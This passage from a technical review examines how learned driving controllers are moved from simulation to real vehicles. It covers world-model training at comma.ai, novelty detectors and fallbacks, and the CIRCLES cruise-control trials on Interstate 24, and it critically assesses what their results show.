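| Original inputs and commands | 236 m | 27% | 9.7 |
| New commands, perfect maps | 132 m | 31% | 13.7 |
| New commands, maps from the camera | 86 m | 30% | 22.4 |

The share of drives with a collision hardly changed, but only because the drives became shorter; collisions per kilometer more than doubled. The final controller completed only 27 percent of separate test routes without a collision. The van still drove in car-following, obstacle-avoidance and stop-sign scenarios without any real training data, which Huang and colleagues present as a proof of concept. The simulated losses suggest that a controller can lose much of its original performance when it is made transferable, before it reaches a real road.

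### Training in a simulator learned from real driving

A simulator built from recordings of real roads starts with realistic images. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained such a simulator at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot. They used up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving.

Recordings alone are a poor way to train a controller. Human drivers rarely let a car drift toward the edge of its lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A controller that only imitates them will eventually make a small error, receive an unfamiliar image and make a larger one. In a learned simulator, the controller can make these errors and practice correcting them. One step works as follows:

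1. The controller receives the recent images and outputs a desired curvature and acceleration.
2. A separate vehicle model computes the car's next position and orientation from that command.
3. The world model, a network trained on the recordings, generates the camera image from the new position.
4. A planning network, which also receives images from a few seconds later in the recording, predicts a path back to where the human driver went. The controller learns to give the commands that follow this path.

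The researchers also tried a simpler simulator that estimates the depth of each recorded image and redraws it from a slightly different position. It works for shifts of up to about 4 m. Larger shifts visibly distort the image, especially at night, and the distortions grow with distance from the recorded path. A controller can learn to steer by these distortions, which don't exist on a real road, so the simulator would create its own domain mismatch. To prevent this, the researchers added noise that limits how much information about each image reaches the part of the network that steers.

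They tested three controllers in a third, hand-built simulator.

| Test | Imitation of recordings | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

As in the Wayve experiment, the error on recordings ranked the methods incorrectly. Imitation had the smallest error but failed most of the driving tests. The much more compute-intensive world model did no better than redrawn images here, although Goff and colleagues expect it to improve with more data and computing power.

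Both simulator-trained controllers then steered real cars for 500 users over about two months. Drivers kept the system on for 48 percent of the distance with the redrawn-image controller and 52 percent with the world-model one. These figures show that people found the steering usable, but they don't measure safety. A conventional cruise controller handled the speed, so the trial didn't test learned braking.

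The world model can also be inaccurate. When the researchers moved the simulated car half a meter sideways, the generated images showed a smaller movement. In training, a controller therefore receives images that show the car straying less than it has.

The vehicle model in step 2 deals with model mismatch. It includes steering delay, wind and other effects, which the researchers vary during training. The world model receives the car's position rather than the command, so engineers can change the steering delay without retraining the image generator. But if the vehicle model omits a delay that the real car has, even perfect images will show the view from the wrong place.

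### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over

Some inputs will fall outside the training distribution, however broad it is. A detector can identify these inputs during the drive and switch control to a fallback, such as a program that brakes to a stop.

Early detectors mostly examined single images. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the controller's training images, so it reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Before comparing an image with its reconstruction, the method picks out the parts of the image that most affect the controller's command, so an unusual cloud does not cause an alarm.

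*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) connected a detector to an emergency response. The detector raised an alarm only when at least three readings in a row exceeded a limit. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car met nine unexpected obstacles, including a vending machine and a garbage container. When the car took no action, it crashed every time.

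Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Suppose a detector checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones. If each flag raises an alarm, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. If an alarm requires three flags in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms occur about once in 28 hours. But successive images are nearly alike, so real errors come in runs and the improvement is smaller. The rule also delays a genuine alarm by at least 0.2 s, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

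More recent detectors add up evidence over time. In the CUSUM method, f is the probability distribution of the readings in familiar conditions and g is their distribution after a change. At each step the detector updates a score,

W = max( 0, previous W + log[ g(reading) / f(reading) ] ),

and raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives faster detection and more false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a method of this kind on software that predicts where vehicles will go. Detection took 8.2 steps on average when the detector had the correct g and 12.4 steps when g was unknown. If a step lasts 0.1 s, the slower detection uses up about 19 m of road at 15 m/s.

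The false-alarm rate remained stable in those tests, while AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895. AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a familiar one. It covers all possible thresholds, so an engineer can't use it to predict how many false alarms the detector will raise, or how many unfamiliar cases it will miss, at the threshold the car uses. The engineer has to measure both rates at that threshold by running the detector on familiar drives left out of its training and on drives with known novelties.

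Switching to a cautious fallback can hurt performance even when the detector correctly flags an unfamiliar input. *Centaur* (2025) reports that adding a fallback to an automated driving system improved its safety scores but cut its progress score from 86.5 to below 15. Better detectors lowered the overall score further because they triggered the fallback more often. *Centaur* instead proposes adjusting the network's weights during the drive, which improved the safety scores while keeping progress high.

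The fallback also has to be safe where the car is. Stopping may be appropriate in front of a vending machine but dangerous in the fast lane of a highway. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) notes that an earlier system planned a path to a preset fallback goal without checking whether the path was safe. Its method, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to choose a goal and plan a safe path during the drive.

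A fallback can work without a novelty detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a learned controller paired with a safety controller. Software computes which states the vehicle could soon reach and switches to the safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This can catch a bad command on a familiar input, which a novelty detector would miss. But the computation needs an accurate model of the vehicle, so model mismatch can make it fail.

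### When the vehicle carries out the right command badly

When the car with late, weak brakes starts braking 45 m from a stopped queue, its controller receives familiar inputs and already commands its maximum deceleration. Randomized images, a translator, a map or a learned simulator with the wrong brakes would at best lead to the same command and the same collision. A detector would not raise an alarm until the gap and speed no longer matched any training drive. The fallback would then have to use the same brakes, and it could help only if it were allowed to brake harder than the controller.

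In *MILER*, Steinecker and colleagues kept the map and the trained controller but removed the virtual car and the feedback controllers, so the commands went straight to the heavier vehicle. The vehicle failed to get around the first curve, drove toward an obstacle and stopped in front of it. In other places it sometimes oscillated strongly or turned too late. The same controller had driven the track with the same kind of map when feedback corrected the vehicle's response.

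The other teams that ran their controllers on real vehicles also handled vehicle behavior separately from the images. Bewley and colleagues calibrated the steering, Samak and colleagues calibrated their simulated vehicles, and Goff and colleagues varied the vehicle model. Better images could not have replaced this work, because an image doesn't show how the brakes will respond to the next command.

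A monitor has to run the one-step test during the drive to detect bad execution. In this example, even an alarm within the first 0.1 s of braking would come too late, because the car is already too close to the queue to stop. If the monitor had measured the weak response during an earlier stop, the controller could have started braking in time.

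## Cruise controllers trained on recorded traffic and driven on Interstate 24

Engineers have to deal with both mismatches before a learned controller drives on a public highway. Researchers from the CIRCLES project ran learned controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville twice, on four automated cars in August 2021 and on a hundred in November 2022. These were production cars in public traffic, unlike the scale-model cars of the roundabout experiments. The controllers set only the speed, to damp stop-and-go waves.

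### Training behind a recorded car

Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a wave-damping controller in a detailed simulation of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. They created waves by imposing a low speed limit at the end of the road. When the controller drove a tenth of the cars, average fuel consumption fell by 25 percent, according to Jang and colleagues. But the Berkeley dissertation *From sim-to-real* describes the simulated waves as very unrealistic. A controller trained on them could encounter quite different braking patterns on a real highway, which would be a domain mismatch.

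For the four-car test, *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from the road where the cars would drive. People drove an instrumented car along a 14.5 km stretch of Interstate 24, and the car logged its own speed, the gap to the car in front and that car's relative speed. The researchers kept the 60 westbound recordings, which cover 772 km and 8.8 hours; most of the eastbound recordings showed free-flowing traffic.

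In the simulator, the car at the front replays the recorded car's speed. The controlled car follows it, and 5 to 25 cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model follow the controlled car. The controller has only three inputs: its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The speed of the car in front was recorded on the highway, so the controller trains on traffic waves that occur there. The other two inputs depend on how the simulated car responds to each command, so they are still subject to model mismatch.

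The average speed in the recordings is about 88 km/h, and much of the data contains no waves. Lichtlé and colleagues kept the fast stretches because congestion on this road often gives way quickly to high speeds, and the controller has to handle the change. In the simulation study *Traffic Smoothing Controllers*, they instead trained on four recordings chosen for their waves and evaluated the controller on six others. Training was faster, and the controller still worked on the new recordings.

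### What the replay leaves out

The replayed car speeds up and slows down as the recorded driver did, whatever the controlled car does behind it. This is a fairly mild simplification, because drivers respond mostly to the traffic in front of them. The simulator's single lane is a more serious simplification, because it means no car ever cuts in.

The logs contained cut-ins, because the instrumented car measured the gap to whichever vehicle was in front. The researchers chose not to replay those vehicles, because whether someone cuts in depends on the gap, and the learned controller keeps different gaps from the human who made the recording. A recorded cut-in might therefore not have happened in front of the controlled car. If the controlled car was following more closely than the human had, the new vehicle could even appear behind it.

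The controller therefore learned to leave long gaps in a simulation where no other cars cut into them. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers*, Lichtlé and colleagues added a lane-changing model, fitted to highway data, in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap and the speed of the car in front. They used this model only to evaluate the finished controller. When 4 percent of cars were controlled, lane changes weakened the damping, but traffic was still smoother than with no controlled cars.

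### Gaps longer than any in training

The reward for the four-car controller penalized gaps above 120 m, and the controller learned to avoid them. Such gaps then stopped appearing in the training drives, and the network gradually stopped responding sensibly to them. Near-collisions can disappear from training in the same way.

Because the network has only three inputs, Lichtlé and colleagues could inspect it directly by plotting its commanded acceleration for different gaps and leader speeds. They found that at high speeds, with gaps above 150 m, it slowly decelerated when it should have been catching up. As a result, the car could settle at either of two gaps, one of them far too long.

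Very long gaps arise easily on the highway. Several cars in front may leave the lane in quick succession. The radar also reports a gap of 250 m whenever it detects no car because the next one is out of range or hidden by a sharp curve.

The researchers corrected this without retraining. They blended the network's command π with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s²:

a = (1 − c)π + 0.75c, where c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10))

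and h is the gap in meters. Suppose the network commands a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². At 150 m, c is 0.95 and the car accelerates at 0.69 m/s². At 90 m, c is only 0.05 and the car decelerates at 0.44 m/s², almost as commanded. At 110 m, however, the deceleration drops to 0.16 m/s², so the blend also weakens some commands within the training range. Additional rules cap the speed at 35 m/s and apply the brakes when the estimated time to collision becomes too short.

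The blend works well when the road ahead is empty, but when a curve hides the car in front from the radar, the blend makes the controlled car accelerate toward it. After four seconds at 0.75 m/s², the controlled car is going 3 m/s faster. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that properly handling a car that the radar has lost would require a memory of earlier inputs. They left that for later work because a network with more inputs is harder to verify and more likely to overfit.

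### Converting acceleration to a target speed

The network outputs an acceleration, but the control system of the Toyota RAV4s accepted a target speed. To convert one into the other, the researchers approximated the car's response as

dv/dt = (v_target − v) / τ,

where v is the current speed and τ is the time constant. If the software sets v_target = v + τa, the formula gives exactly the desired acceleration a. From measurements of the car, they obtained τ = 0.6 s. At 20 m/s, a desired deceleration of 1 m/s² therefore becomes a target speed of 19.4 m/s. If the true value of τ were 0.8 s, the car would deliver only 75 percent of the desired deceleration.

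This conversion is meant to correct the size of the response, but it doesn't remove the lag. The coefficients in the paper's more detailed vehicle model imply that acceleration lags the command with a time constant of about 0.64 s. Acceleration changes as soon as the command does in both the simpler formula and the training simulator.

A hand-written safety rule called FollowerStopper then checks the target speed. When the gap is too short for the closing speed, the rule substitutes a lower speed, down to zero. The researchers added the rule after training, so the controller had not experienced its interventions in the simulator. They adjusted the rule to intervene in fewer situations.

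### Tests before heavy traffic

The modified controller then went through a series of tests, each with more real parts or harder traffic.

| Stage | Controller's inputs | What carries out the command | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo simulation | simulated | simulated car with different dynamics | sensitivity to either mismatch |
| "Ghost" leader | gap to a virtual car | real car | model mismatch |
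| Human in the loop | real sensors | human driver | domain mismatch |
| Quiet freeway | real sensors | real car | both mismatches together, in easy traffic |
| Interstate 24 | real sensors | real car | both mismatches together, with waves and cut-ins |

The controller followed a simulated car in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. The car accelerated steadily, varied its speed in waves, or repeatedly started and stopped. The vehicle dynamics and the size of the time steps differed from those in training. The test shows whether the controller depends on details of the simulator it was trained in, though Gazebo also only approximates real driving.

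The real car follows a ghost leader, a vehicle that exists only in software. The computer subtracts the distance the real car has travelled from the virtual car's position and passes the resulting gap to the controller. If the real car brakes too late, it collides only with the virtual car, so nobody is hurt. Radar doesn't measure this gap, so the test can't detect whether the radar misses a vehicle or misreads a distance.

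The human-in-the-loop test used real sensors on a fast road with little traffic. A passenger read out the controller's desired speed from time to time, and the driver tried to follow it. An unreasonable speed would point to a problem with the inputs or the network, since the car's automatic control was not involved. But a person can't follow commands that change several times a second, so the test is more useful for finding large errors than small ones.

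The computer controlled the real car using real sensors only after that, at first when the freeway was quiet. A quiet freeway has few waves and few cut-ins. Cut-ins were the main feature missing from training, so the road tests also largely lacked them until the cars entered heavy traffic. The drivers had instructions to switch off the controller if they had any doubt about it.

### What the four-car runs measured

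Lichtlé and colleagues tested this controller on the highway in three runs on the morning of August 6, 2021. Four automated cars and seven human-driven cars travelled in a single lane. Two of the human-driven cars went at the front to sample the traffic before the automated cars could affect it. Other drivers cut in and out of the line. The runs were safe and smooth.

To compare simulation with reality, the researchers replayed the traffic in front of an automated car and had a simulated copy of the car follow it. They assumed other drivers would change lanes at the same times and places. If a cut-in would have left the simulated car with a smaller gap than the real car had, they increased the simulated gap to match. For example, if a cut-in would have shrunk the simulated gap from 50 m to 10 m, while the real car had 25 m, they set the simulated gap to 25 m.

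The real and simulated speeds matched closely, and both cars kept a gap of roughly three seconds. The matching speeds are weak evidence that the simulator models the vehicle's dynamics accurately, because any car that follows another for long has to drive at about the same speed. The similar gaps are stronger evidence, since a car that brakes late gets too close. However, the adjustment at cut-ins makes the two gaps more alike, and the remaining differences appeared around lane changes. The comparison therefore supports the simulator's accuracy in ordinary following but is much weaker evidence of its accuracy when another driver cuts in.

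The fuel savings come entirely from simulation, including those calculated from the highway test:

| Evaluation | Controlled car | Other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with training recordings | 16% | 10% on average across the platoon |
| Simulation with recordings from the highway test | 8% | small gains |
| Highway drives | not measured | not measured |

Both simulations compare the controlled car with a simulated human driver in its place. The 16 percent saving was measured on the recordings used for training, and Lichtlé and colleagues expect imperfect actuators, cut-ins and real drivers to reduce it. The 8 percent saving comes from new recordings made on a day with little congestion, when there were few waves to damp. The two figures therefore can't show how much of the saving was lost because of model mismatch or domain mismatch.

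### Controlling the car's own cruise control

For the hundred-car test, the researchers needed a vehicle they could equip in large numbers. They could do this with the Nissan Rogue because of its adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars. Jang and colleagues had already developed a controller that commands acceleration, but they deployed one that changes the cruise control's settings.

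| | Acceleration controller | Cruise-control controller |
|---|---|---|
| Output | acceleration from −3 to 1.5 m/s² | maximum speed and one of three gap settings |
| Information about the car in front | its speed and the gap | whether there is one within about 80 m |
| What handles ordinary braking behind a slower car | the network | the manufacturer's cruise control |
| Number of cars it could run on | a few | nearly 100 |

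Commanding a speed makes some kinds of model mismatch less important. Like the feedback controllers described earlier, a cruise control keeps correcting the car's speed, even if the car is heavily loaded or climbing a hill. The manufacturer's safety functions also remain in place.

But the simulator now has to predict how the cruise control will respond to a new setting. Jang and colleagues trained with an approximate model of the cruise control. If the real system responds later than the model, or brakes harder behind a slower car, there is still model mismatch. Lichtlé and colleagues also cite studies in which every commercial cruise control tested amplified traffic waves, so the manufacturer's system can work against the learned controller.

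The network also has less control. It can't directly request a particular acceleration or braking force. The gap settings correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, so to open a three-second gap like the one in the four-car test, the network has to set a speed below that of the car in front until the gap grows. Jang and colleagues accept this in return for a method that works on more types of vehicle.

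Removing the exact gap from the inputs reduces one source of domain mismatch, because an error in the measured distance can affect the network only if it changes whether a car is reported as nearby. The cruise control still uses its own distance measurement. The low-speed network also receives the last ten speeds it requested, which helps it allow for a late response.

The deployed system combined two networks and switched between them at 60 mph. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network slowed vehicles by 28 to 34 percent, so the researchers trained a second network for high speeds. The table compares simulation results for the combined system, controlling 4 percent of cars, with results for simulated human drivers. The ranges cover two versions of the software that supplies target speeds.

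| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved per mile | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 17 to 23% | −2% |
| Free flow | none | less than +1% |

In another simulation of congested traffic based on Interstate 24 data, fuel economy rose by about 9 percent. The saving depends on how many waves there are, so it is risky to quote one figure for the controller.

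### Traffic data that are three minutes old

The controllers' target speeds are based on three-minute-old traffic data from INRIX, a company that reports average speeds. Each average covers 60 seconds, all lanes and usually 500 to 800 m of road.

A wave moving backward at 5 m/s travels 900 m in three minutes, which is more than the length of a typical segment. A car may therefore reach the braking traffic while its data still show the wave farther ahead. Averaging over lanes can also hide a queue in the car's own lane if the other lanes are moving. Software called the speed planner turns the averages into a smooth profile of target speeds, but it can't recover detail missing from the data.

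In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers*, Lichtlé and colleagues trained the controller on the INRIX data available when each recording was made, so that the delay in the data wouldn't become a domain mismatch. The controller could then learn how much to rely on delayed data. If they had given it the exact speeds of traffic ahead, it might have learned to depend on information that no real car would receive. They also tested the controller in simulation without the target speeds and found that it remained effective. That result is for the acceleration controller, so it doesn't establish how the Nissans would perform without the data.

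### Faults found on the road

Before the test week, Jang and colleagues checked that the network gave the same output for the same inputs in the car's software as in the training software. This rules out conversion errors, which could otherwise look like domain mismatch. They then found further problems on test drives.

One was acceleration, a network input that the researchers did not read directly from the car. They calculated it from changes in speed over 0.1 s and averaged the last four results. If each speed reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, a single calculated acceleration has an error of about 0.7 m/s². Averaging reduces this to about 0.18 m/s², but the result describes the car's motion about 0.2 s earlier.

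Drivers also found some speed changes uncomfortable, so the researchers kept each new speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, for example, the network could request 35 to 55 mph. These limits add a model mismatch unless the simulator includes them too.

During the test week, a small group of cars usually tried out the next version of the software while the main fleet ran the current one. The faults were:

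| Day, November 2022 | Cars with the learned controller | Reported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | 5 | cruise control responded late; target speeds missing or stuck at default values; direction of travel unreliable; speed setting jumped to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | 8 | none listed; bad weather kept the main fleet off the road |
| Wednesday 16 | over 80, plus 10 trial cars | some eastbound positions identified as westbound; target-speed server offline for about 10 minutes |
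| Thursday 17 | over 80, plus 10 trial cars | target-speed server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday 18 | 100 | none listed |

The late cruise control is a model mismatch, and Jang and colleagues list no specific correction for it among the next day's changes. Most of the other faults affected the information reaching the controller. The direction error, for example, is one that a simulator would be unlikely to contain. The controller was supposed to run only westbound, and the software inferred the direction from whether the car's latitude was increasing. When a car stood still in traffic, small errors in its satellite position could make it appear to be moving the other way, so the controller could switch off in the conditions it was meant for. The researchers replaced this rule with one that compared the car's positions against a map of the road and took a vote among the last ten.

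### Results from a hundred cars

A system of 276 cameras tracked vehicles along 4.2 miles of the highway. Jang and colleagues analyzed traffic between 7 and 9 a.m. from Wednesday to Friday and grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Among vehicles closer behind a controlled car, speeds varied less, average speed was lower, and estimated fuel use was lower and less variable.

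In slower traffic on Friday morning, the combined spread of speed and acceleration was smaller for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car than for those 300 to 600 m behind. The determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of this spread, was 10.23 for the nearer group and 14.40 for the farther one. This 29 percent difference corresponds to a 16 percent smaller area on a plot of acceleration against speed.

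Successful damping would produce these patterns, but other explanations are possible. Cars are closer together in dense traffic, so more of the vehicles within 300 m of a controlled car may already have been in congestion. Their speeds would then be lower and might vary less even if the controller had no effect.

Lower fuel use near the controlled cars also doesn't prove that drivers needed less fuel for their trips, because the study estimates fuel use per unit of time, based on each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. A car that uses 5 percent less fuel per second while travelling 5 percent slower uses the same amount per mile.

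Each 50 m distance group contains more than 2.5 million data points but far fewer independent observations, because the cameras recorded an average of 440 points for each vehicle track of about 18 seconds, and all the data come from three mornings. The server that supplied target speeds had faults on two of those mornings.

Jang and colleagues also compared Friday's traffic with Tuesday's, when the main fleet wasn't running, and found less pronounced clusters of slow and fast driving on Friday. Tuesday's bad weather could explain some of that difference. The researchers reject comparisons between days as a way to measure energy savings, because traffic varies too much from day to day.

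The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and give no percentage for fuel saved on the road. A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off at random times during the same mornings, let traffic settle after each change, and compare fuel use per mile. Repeating this over many days would separate the controllers' effect from ordinary changes in traffic.
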